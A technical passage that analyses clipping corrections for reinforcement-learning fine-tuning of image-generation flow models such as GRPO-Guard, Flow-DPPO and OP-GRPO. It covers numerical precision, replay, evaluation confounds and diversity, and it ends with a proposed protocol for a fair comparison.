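Rounding can make the velocities computed in sampling and training differ slightly, even when the weights are identical. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in fp16 and 0.008 apart in bf16. Both formats have 16 bits, but bf16 uses fewer of them for precision so that it can cover a wider range of values.

Suppose the velocities computed in sampling and training differ by a typical 0.008 per coordinate, and the errors are independent of the sampled noise. At t = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, this moves the mean by about 0.001 per coordinate. Before the policy has changed at all, the methods would measure:

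| Method | Effect of rounding alone | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Log-ratio spread of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| GRPO-Guard | Normalized log-ratio spread of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flow-DPPO | Averaged KL of 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

Flow-GRPO would clip nothing, GRPO-Guard would have 61% of its samples outside the clip range, and Flow-DPPO's KL would be about 100 times its threshold. An error of 0.001, typical of fp16 rounding, would be harmless for GRPO-Guard but still put Flow-DPPO slightly over its threshold. Corrections that restore clipping therefore need sampling and training to agree much more closely than the method they replace does.

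Rounding also causes trouble in language models. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the instability in reinforcement learning for these models to the bf16 format, which they argue is the root cause. Earlier work had tried to fix the instability by changing the algorithm or the engineering.

For models that have to run in bf16, such as FLUX and the video model Wan, Liu and colleagues report better results from training only on high-noise steps, where rounding affects the log-probability less. This restriction should help RatioNorm less than it helps Flow-GRPO, because multiplying by w cancels the effect of the noise level. With equal step sizes, the same velocity error then causes the same false clipping at every timestep.

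A more general remedy is to recompute the old means with the training code before the first update. This takes an extra pass through the network for every stored step, but both means then come from the same calculation, so the ratio starts at 1 if that calculation is repeatable. The images still come from a slightly different policy, but this mismatch no longer triggers clipping.

Values computed outside the network also need enough precision. verl-omni's sampler converts latents to float32 before computing the next one, which Bytedance say avoids precision issues. This can't undo rounding inside the network, but it prevents further rounding. If a trainer stored the old means in bf16 for a latent with values around 1, the typical error would be 0.0017 per coordinate. At t = 0.5, RatioNorm's recentring term would then add about 6 × 10⁻⁶ to every log-ratio, three times the clip range. Every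 sample would start above the upper bound, so high-reward images would contribute no gradient from the first update.

The final ratio also has to stay in float32. Near 1, a range of 2 × 10⁻⁶ spans about 17 float32 values. In either 16-bit format, both bounds round to exactly 1.

### GRPO-Guard in verl-omni

verl-omni's formulas for GRPO-Guard match the paper's for Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, except that they average over coordinates instead of summing. The library minimizes a loss where the paper maximizes an objective, so it negates the two terms and takes their maximum instead of their minimum.

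However, the verl-omni documentation for the method by Wang and colleagues attributes the problem to using a single noise sample per denoising step, which it says causes high-variance gradients and aggressive clipping, while the paper attributes it to the left shift and the uneven spread. More noise samples would not remove the shift, because it is the mean of the log-ratio. Someone relying on the documentation might look for an overall clip fraction that is too high and miss an upper clip fraction of zero.

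The library's example script trains the image generator Qwen-Image to render text, using the paper's clip range of 2 × 10⁻⁶. According to the documentation, the script differs from the Flow-GRPO script only in its loss, clip range and experiment name, so it keeps the same learning rate. The paper, however, lowered the learning rate along with the clip range. A higher rate moves the policy further per update, so the same clip range may clip more samples than it did in the paper.

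### Updates per batch

With only one update per batch, these thresholds have no effect. Flow-DPPO is then identical to Flow-GRPO with the same sampler and KL penalty, and GRPO-Guard differs from Flow-GRPO only in how it weights the denoising steps.

In the official Flow-GRPO code, Liu and colleagues get their recommended two updates by accumulating gradients over half of the sampling batches. The division rounds down, so an odd number of sampling batches can change the number of updates. With three batches, the trainer accumulates over one batch at a time and makes three updates. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the number of updates, because the trainer then needs a different number of sampling batches to collect the same number of images.

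A given threshold also clips more samples when there are more updates. Suppose RatioNorm clips 16% of samples at each bound on the second update. If the policy keeps moving in the same direction at the same rate, it will have moved three times as far by the fourth update, and 37% will cross each bound. A limit on movement should clip more as the policy moves further, but a range tuned for two updates may slow learning with four.

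Liu and colleagues warn that Flow-GRPO-Fast, which trains on only one or two denoising steps per image, may crash without a relatively small clip range. They don't give a reason or a value, so the per-step clip fractions are the best guide for choosing the range.

### Replaying older images

*OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes reuse further by keeping good images for later batches. It stores the highest-reward image from each group in a buffer if that image's reward exceeds the lowest one there. The buffer holds at most one image per prompt, and stored rewards decay over time so that newer images can replace older ones. When a prompt comes from the buffer, the trainer generates one fewer image than usual and adds the stored one to the group.

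A replayed image comes from an earlier policy than the one at the start of the current batch. Dividing the current probability by that earlier policy's probability would correct for its age, but clipping would then measure drift over many batches. Zhang and colleagues found that this clipped more than 40% of replayed samples. They instead keep the usual ratio for clipping, with the policy from the start of the batch in the denominator. The whole objective for a replayed image is then multiplied by a separate weight:

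weight = product over the denoising steps of p_old / p_earlier

This reduced the clipped share to 11.8%.

Late denoising steps need separate treatment. The log-probabilities of replayed images stayed fairly stable for most of generation but dropped sharply in the last few steps, where the sampler adds little noise and small differences between policies therefore have a larger effect. OP-GRPO keeps the stored latents only up to a chosen step and has the current policy regenerate the rest. Training became unstable without this regeneration and diverged without the importance weight.

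On average, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% as many training steps. OP-GRPO's best scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were slightly higher: 0.96 against 0.95 on GenEval, 0.93 against 0.92 for text rendering, and 23.64 against 23.32 on PickScore. Replaying more images sped up learning but made it less stable.

The weight can't correct for the way the buffer selects images, although Zhang and colleagues say it keeps the update unbiased. A ratio of probabilities is the right correction only if the images are random draws from the earlier policy, and the buffer holds only the best ones. The weight also depends heavily on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities. If the path variances between the two older policies add up to 10 over all steps, the median weight with sums is 0.007, so most replayed images would barely affect the update. With averages, the weight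 stays close to 1 and corrects almost nothing.

Adding RatioNorm to replay would need one more change, because its recentring is correct only if x_s − μ_old is pure noise. For a replayed image, this difference also includes the policy's movement since it generated the image. Suppose the policy has moved just far enough in the current batch to reach RatioNorm's clip range at t = 0.5, and had moved ten times as far in the same direction in earlier batches. The normalized log-ratio would then be centred about six standard deviations below zero, and nearly every replayed sample would fall below the lower bound. Storing the noise originally drawn for each step and using it in place of (x_s − μ_old)/w would remove this shift.

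## Judging whether a correction reduces over-optimization

A correction can appear to prevent over-optimization simply because it slows training. Image quality falls as the policy learns to exploit the proxy reward, so a model that has learned less will usually produce better images after the same number of training steps. A fair comparison would measure each method's image quality at the same proxy reward. The GRPO-Guard experiments come closest to this, because the compared models ended with nearly equal proxy rewards.

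### GRPO-Guard's scores at matched steps

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues added their correction to Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and to DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, with no KL penalty in either case. They compared corrected and uncorrected models after the same number of training steps:

| Model and proxy reward | Steps | Proxy, uncorrected | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, uncorrected | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
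|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, text rendering | 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A gold score of 1.00 means quality equal to the untrained generator's. GRPO-Guard had the higher gold score in all five comparisons, and its proxy reward was almost as high.

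GRPO-Guard's benefit varied by task. In text-rendering training on SD3.5, it kept nearly all of the original quality, while Flow-GRPO lost 12%. In GenEval training on the same model, GRPO-Guard avoided only about a third of Flow-GRPO's loss, and quality still ended 11% below the original model's.

GRPO-Guard also did better on skills that the reward didn't cover. Training for text accuracy lowered SD3.5's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52 with Flow-GRPO, but raised it to 0.65 with GRPO-Guard. Training for GenEval raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.59 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.71 with GRPO-Guard.

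Comparing checkpoints at equal step counts still favours the slower learner when the proxy reward is close to its maximum. A text-rendering score of 0.93 leaves little room for improvement, but image quality can keep falling as training continues. If Flow-GRPO had already reached 0.93 at step 300, for example, that checkpoint would be the right one to compare with GRPO-Guard's at step 480, and the quality gap would probably be smaller.

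### What the gold score measures

The gold score averages ratings from three models: HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Wang and colleagues divide each rating by the untrained generator's rating before averaging. They compute all the ratings on the PickScore validation prompts, so the gold score measures quality on general requests, even for a model trained to write signs.

The division gives ImageReward too much influence. ImageReward scores can be negative and their zero point is arbitrary, so a ratio of two scores has no fixed meaning. In text rendering on SD3.5, ImageReward was 1.06 before training, 0.82 after Flow-GRPO and 1.06 after GRPO-Guard. The difference between the two trained models' ImageReward scores accounts for about two thirds of the difference between their gold scores. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score wouldn't change how it ranks images, but would shrink the gold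 score difference from 0.11 to about 0.075. This problem affects the size of the difference but not its direction, because all three ratings favoured GRPO-Guard in every comparison.

A bigger weakness is that the gold score can't detect over-optimization when the proxy reward is also a preference model. Training on PickScore raised the gold score well above 1 with both methods (1.16 and 1.20), because models that learn from human preferences tend to reward similar images. But Wang and colleagues found distorted bodies and nearly identical faces in Flow-GRPO's images from this run, so the gold scores are weak evidence of which model had over-optimized more.

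The score may also understate visible damage. DanceGRPO's gold scores fell only to 0.96 and 0.88, but its images developed clear horizontal and vertical stripes.

### The learning-rate confound

GRPO-Guard also used lower learning rates than the uncorrected methods, 0.0001 against 0.0003 on SD3.5 and 0.0002 against 0.0003 on FLUX.1-dev.

With AdamW, cutting the learning rate to a third makes each update about a third as large. For the same number of updates per batch, the path variance λ is about a ninth as large, since it grows with the square of the policy's movement. This would reduce the need for clipping even without RatioNorm.

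Comparing the models at the same proxy reward doesn't remove the confound. Part of each update follows the reward and part is random error in the gradient. Over n updates, the useful movement grows roughly in proportion to n and the random movement in proportion to √n. A run with a third of the learning rate needs three times as many updates to make the same useful movement, but accumulates about 42% less random movement. It could therefore reach the same reward with less damage to the images.

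Two results suggest that the learning rate isn't the whole explanation. On FLUX.1-dev, the rates differed by a factor of only 1.5, yet the gain in gold score after GenEval training was the largest of the five. When Ping and colleagues trained SD3.5 with both methods at a learning rate of 0.0003, GRPO-Guard still outperformed Flow-GRPO. Neither result shows how much of the original 0.11 gain in text rendering came from the lower rate. Running Flow-GRPO at 0.0001 would show this.

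### What the ablation isolates

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of GRPO-Guard on text rendering with SD3.5, training each version for 480 steps. They also tested the step weights from TempFlow-GRPO on an otherwise uncorrected Flow-GRPO. They give the results as curves:

| Version | Ratio that determines clipping | Gradient size across steps at the first update | Result compared with Flow-GRPO |
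|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correction | Recentred | Unchanged | Gold score fell much less |
| RatioNorm | Recentred and multiplied by the noise scale w | Proportional to step size | Gold score fell less still, proxy rose slightly more slowly than with mean correction |
| Full GRPO-Guard | Same as RatioNorm | Equal | Proxy rose moderately faster, gold score fell much less |
| TempFlow-GRPO's weights | Uncorrected | Proportional to step size | Proxy rose much faster, gold score fell much earlier |

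Mean correction leaves the first update on each batch unchanged, so any benefit has to come from later updates, when clipping can act. In the earlier example at t = 0.1, Flow-GRPO removes the gradients of nearly all low-reward images and almost no high-reward ones, while mean correction removes about 14% of each. Mean correction therefore removes fewer gradients in total, so any benefit at such a step would have to come from clipping high- and low-reward images at the same rate rather than from clipping more.

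Comparing RatioNorm with TempFlow-GRPO's weights is even more informative, because their gradients differ only after the first update, when they clip different samples and RatioNorm removes the −d term. Yet TempFlow-GRPO's weights made over-optimization start earlier, while RatioNorm delayed it. If both versions used the same learning rate, the weights can't explain the difference, and clipping is the most likely cause.

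Wang and colleagues specify the ratio and the loss weight for each version but not the learning rate. If they trained RatioNorm at 0.0001 and the TempFlow-GRPO version at 0.0003, the difference could explain much of the result.

Going from mean correction to RatioNorm changes both clipping and the balance of gradients, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Going from RatioNorm to full GRPO-Guard changes only the weights, since the factor 1/h applies after clipping. The ablation doesn't include a version with GRPO-Guard's weights and Flow-GRPO's clipping, which would show whether the weights help without the corrected ratio.

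The ablation covers one model and one task and does not measure variation between runs. It supports the claim that balanced clipping matters, but it is too limited to estimate how much.

### Human raters and the KL penalty

Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images from GRPO-Guard and the uncorrected methods on the GenEval and text-rendering tasks. They judged image quality, how well the image matched the prompt, and overall quality. In the paper, Wang and colleagues describe a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality. On their project page, they also claim an advantage in matching the prompt, which is missing from the paper's summary of the result.

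The human comparison is useful support for the gold score because people can notice damage that rating models miss. But it was an easy test, since the uncorrected models had already visibly collapsed. A more useful test would have people compare GRPO-Guard with an earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint that has the same text accuracy. That gap is likely to be smaller, and 100 pairs might be too few to detect it. If a method wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate is about 50% to 70%.

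In the supplement, Wang and colleagues added the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, to both Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard in text rendering. The penalty made Flow-GRPO learn much more slowly. GRPO-Guard consistently did better than Flow-GRPO when both used the penalty, so the correction still helps when combined with it.

GRPO-Guard without the penalty also learned faster than Flow-GRPO with it. This is a practical advantage, but slower learning doesn't necessarily produce a worse final model. In the original Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalty preserved image quality with almost no loss of final text accuracy. A longer run with the penalty alone may give a similar result to GRPO-Guard. Settling this would require training both methods to the same accuracy, with several penalty strengths for Flow-GRPO.

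*GDRO* (2026), an independent paper that proposes a different training method based on group-level rewards, also found that Flow-GRPO over-optimizes. Trained with a learning rate of 0.0003, Flow-GRPO produced oversized text in the text-rendering task and nearly flat drawings in the GenEval task. Both problems got worse as training raised the scores to 0.95 for text rendering and 0.89 for GenEval. This confirms that over-optimization is real, but it doesn't test whether clipping causes it. *GDRO*'s own method was more robust but didn't prevent all reward hacking either.

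### Flow-DPPO's comparison at one learning rate

Ping and colleagues trained every model at 0.0003, which removes the learning-rate confound. They report the reward on GenEval2 and the PickScore on unfamiliar prompts. In the table, each cell gives GenEval2 first and PickScore second:

| Model and rewards | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, GenEval2 only | 12.4 / 19.99 | 56.6 / 19.33 | 85.8 / 19.94 | 78.9 / 20.45 |
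| FLUX.2 klein, GenEval2 only | 25.4 / 20.05 | 84.5 / 20.84 | 82.8 / 18.45 | 85.1 / 21.27 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval2 only | 23.3 / 21.91 | 87.8 / 21.85 | 87.6 / 21.03 | 90.7 / 21.60 |
| SD3.5, four rewards | 12.4 / 19.99 | 39.9 / 22.07 | 47.8 / 22.32 | 48.1 / 22.58 |
| FLUX.2 klein, four rewards | 25.4 / 20.05 | 46.8 / 22.62 | 49.0 / 21.99 | 57.7 / 22.90 |

PickScore was one of the four rewards in the last two rows, so it is an independent check on quality only in the first three.

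On SD3.5, GRPO-Guard got a much higher reward than Flow-GRPO and preserved quality better. On FLUX.2 klein, it did worse than Flow-GRPO on both reward and quality. On FLUX.1-dev, the rewards were nearly equal, but PickScore fell by 0.88 points with GRPO-Guard and by only 0.06 with Flow-GRPO. This contradicts the original GRPO-Guard result on the same model, where the correction raised the quality scores.

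Differences in settings may explain part of the contradiction. Ping and colleagues trained GRPO-Guard on FLUX with a higher learning rate than Wang and colleagues used (0.0003 instead of 0.0002) and with a clip range twice as wide as in the original GenEval runs. They also used the same clip range for SD3.5 with 10 denoising steps and FLUX.2 klein with 14. Shorter steps move the mean less, so GRPO-Guard's clipping was about 40% looser on FLUX.2 klein. The original FLUX.1-dev experiment applied the correction to DanceGRPO, which has a different noise schedule from Flow-GRPO.

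All of these runs trained on only three random steps from the first half of generation, where the left shift should be mildest. On the warped ten-step grid used earlier, the same velocity change makes λ about 50 times larger at the last step than at the fifth. The experiments therefore test only high-noise steps, but GRPO-Guard's success on SD3.5 suggests that restoring clipping there can help.

Flow-DPPO beat Flow-GRPO on reward in all five rows and on PickScore in all but the FLUX.1-dev row. On SD3.5 with one reward, it preserved more quality than GRPO-Guard but reached a lower reward, so the final scores alone can't show which method over-optimized less. A GRPO-Guard checkpoint with a reward of about 79 would allow a direct comparison.

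Ping and colleagues also measured how far each model had drifted from the reference model by the end of training. These are the KL divergences, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model and rewards | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, GenEval2 only | 2.34 | 2.05 | 1.16 |
| SD3.5, four rewards | 3.81 | 3.33 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2 klein, GenEval2 only | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| FLUX.2 klein, four rewards | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

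In every row, the model that drifted least had the highest PickScore on unfamiliar prompts, and the one that drifted most had the lowest. In each of the four pairs of runs that used the CPS sampler, the model that drifted less also scored higher. So GRPO-Guard preserved quality when it reduced drift and damaged it when it increased drift.

So the corrections may work only by limiting total drift, which a trainer could also do with a KL penalty, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping. The pattern doesn't prove this, because a model that over-optimizes for some other reason would also drift. Because it remains possible, a good test has to compare the corrections with these simpler methods.

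### λ-Controlled GRPO's task scores

The experiments in *λ-Controlled GRPO* mostly compare its method with RatioNorm and focus on the training reward. For SD3.5, Wang and colleagues used a single GPU, smaller groups and short runs. They chose each method's best checkpoint on 256 prompts and tested it on 762 others, so the choice of checkpoint did not inflate the test score.

In text rendering, λ-Controlled GRPO scored 0.583 on the test prompts, compared with 0.563 for RatioNorm. It rendered the complete text correctly in 14.4% of images, against 13.0% for RatioNorm, a difference of 11 images. It rendered at least a contiguous part of the text in 22.8%, against 19.3%, a difference of 27 images. Treating the two sets of images as independent gives 95% intervals for these differences of roughly −2 to +5 percentage points for complete text and −0.6 to +7.6 for partial text. Since both methods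 used the same prompts, a paired analysis could give narrower intervals. On the 256 validation prompts, RatioNorm had the higher average score, 0.574 against 0.566, although λ-Controlled GRPO rendered the complete text more often.

These scores are also close to those of untrained SD3.5, which scored 0.58 in *GRPO-Guard* and 0.59 in the original Flow-GRPO experiments. Differences in evaluation settings could affect the comparison, but the runs stopped far short of the 0.93 or 0.94 accuracy at which Flow-GRPO over-optimized. The runs can show which method learns faster at the start, but not which one better prevents over-optimization later.

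λ-Controlled GRPO had a clearer advantage with PickScore as the reward. It averaged 0.8358 against RatioNorm's 0.8283, a difference of 0.0075 (95% interval 0.0059 to 0.0092), and scored higher on 61.3% of prompts. The interval covers only variation between prompts for one pair of trained models, so retraining both with different random seeds could change the difference by more than the interval suggests.

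The late fall in RatioNorm's PickScore, described earlier, shows that training stopped improving the proxy reward itself. It is not evidence for or against over-optimization, because the published results for these runs include no other quality measures.

The FLUX.1-dev experiments used eight GPUs, one seed per method and an uncorrected Flow-GRPO baseline:

| Reward | Flow-GRPO | RatioNorm | λ-Controlled GRPO |
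|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.8430 | 0.8383 | 0.8429 |
| Text rendering | 0.6434 | 0.6453 | 0.6606 |
| GenEval | 0.6545 | 0.6569 | 0.6538 |

On PickScore, λ-Controlled GRPO beat RatioNorm by 0.0046 (interval 0.0036 to 0.0057) but did no better than Flow-GRPO (difference −0.0001, interval −0.0013 to 0.0011). It had the best text-rendering score, but the intervals for its advantage included zero. The GenEval scores were statistically indistinguishable.

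Wang and colleagues therefore describe the FLUX results as directional support rather than proof of consistently better task performance. The results give no reason to prefer λ-Controlled GRPO to uncorrected Flow-GRPO on PickScore, and they don't measure its effect on over-optimization.

### Whether the corrections preserve diversity

*GRPO-Guard* claims that its method preserves diversity as well as quality, and supports the diversity claim with a set of example images. After PickScore training, Flow-GRPO drew almost the same face from different random seeds, while GRPO-Guard's faces varied. The examples show that Flow-GRPO can lose diversity, but a few chosen prompts can't show how often this happens or how much GRPO-Guard helps. The gold score can't measure diversity because it rates images one at a time, so ten copies of an attractive portrait would score as well as ten different portraits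 of the same quality.

There is also a reason to expect diversity loss even with perfect clipping. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide the possible images for a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or styles. If w_k is the share of images in mode k and R_k is its average reward, training changes the shares approximately as

dw_k/dt = w_k·(R_k − average reward over all modes)

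Suppose two modes start with equal shares and one has a slightly higher average reward. Its share reaches 73% when the reward difference times the training time is 1, and 95% when the product is 3. Even a tiny difference eventually leaves only one mode. Clipping can slow this process, but in this model it doesn't change the outcome.

The early denoising steps affect diversity most. Liu and colleagues generated images that shared latents up to a chosen step and then diverged, and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. GRPO-Guard restores clipping at these high-noise steps, which should slow the loss of modes, but it also gives them more weight in each update, which could speed up the loss.

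*DiverseGRPO*, which shares two authors with *GRPO-Guard*, adds a reward for rare kinds of image and constrains early steps more strongly. Liu and colleagues report 13% to 18% more diversity at matched quality scores. Testing the earlier claim requires this kind of measurement.

*MEND* (2026), which presents another reinforcement learning method for flow models, takes five images for each of 200 prompts and averages the distance between every pair of images from the same prompt. It measures distance with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) also uses the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct images in a set. For eight images, the score ranges from 1 if all are identical to 8 if all are completely different.

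The two measures can disagree. If eight images consist of four copies each of two completely different pictures, their average pairwise distance is 0.57 and their Vendi Score is 2. Eight images that each differ from all the others by 0.57 have the same average distance but a Vendi Score of about 5.3. The average distance alone would therefore not reveal the collapse into two pictures. Random artifacts can also raise either measure without adding useful variety, so the images being compared must have similar quality.

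### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test has to separate clipping from the balance of gradients. The following runs do this for Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, where w is the noise scale and h is the step size. Multiplying the loss by the given factor sets the relative gradient size of each step at the first update:

| Run | Clipping rule | Loss multiplied by | Gradient balance at the first update |
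|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | Flow-GRPO |
| B | Flow-GRPO | 1 | Flow-GRPO |
| C | Mean correction | 1 | Flow-GRPO |
| D | RatioNorm | 1/w | Flow-GRPO |
| E | Flow-GRPO | w/h | Equal steps |
| F | RatioNorm | 1/h | Equal steps |
| G | Flow-DPPO's mask | 1 | Flow-GRPO |

Run F is GRPO-Guard. Comparing B with D shows the effect of RatioNorm's clipping, and comparing B with E shows the effect of the weights. If the difference between E and F is larger than that between B and D, each change is more effective when combined with the other. Run A shows whether Flow-GRPO's existing clipping does anything useful.

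The remaining settings should follow these rules:

1. Use the same prompts, sampler, denoising steps, group size and number of updates per batch (at least two) in every run.
2. Tune the learning rate separately for each run, trying at least 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. Choose it on validation prompts, using the same rule for every method.
3. Save checkpoints often, and compare models when they first reach the same proxy reward, such as 0.80, 0.90 and 0.93 in text rendering. Include early-stopped versions of Flow-GRPO. Pan (2026), in *NormGuard*, applied a similar check to another method and found that early stopping did not explain its gains.
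4. Repeat each run with several seeds. If the gold score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about seven seeds per method. The true variation is unknown, so a small pilot should measure it first.
5. Report each unused quality score separately, and have people compare images without knowing which method made them. When the proxy reward is a preference model, include checks of a different kind, such as distorted anatomy and visible artifacts.
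6. Measure diversity within each prompt with both pairwise distance and the Vendi Score, using the same starting noise for every model.
7. Add Flow-GRPO runs with several KL penalty strengths, and plot quality against drift from the reference model as well as against the proxy reward.

The evaluation must also use the same classifier-free guidance strength for every model, because guidance affects both PickScore and diversity. In the *MEND* evaluation, raising guidance from 1 to 4.5 increased untrained SD3.5's PickScore from 20.58 to 22.35. This 1.77-point increase is several times larger than GRPO-Guard's 0.5-point advantage over Flow-GRPO after text training.

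If RatioNorm preserves more quality at the same proxy reward even when each method uses its best learning rate, the correction does more than slow training. If the advantage disappears when the models have also drifted equally far, the correction probably works by limiting drift, and a KL penalty may have the same effect. An advantage that remains at equal drift would suggest that balanced clipping also changes what the model learns.

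The full test would take about 210,000 GPU-hours, before adding the KL penalty. Each of the seven methods would need three runs to try learning rates and seven more with different seeds, for a total of 70 runs. Ping and colleagues used roughly 3,000 GPU-hours per run, or about 90,000 for their main results. Text rendering on SD3.5 would be a sensible first test because over-optimization appeared there within 480 steps. Runs B, D, E and F would be enough to separate the effect of RatioNorm's clipping from that of the gradient weights.
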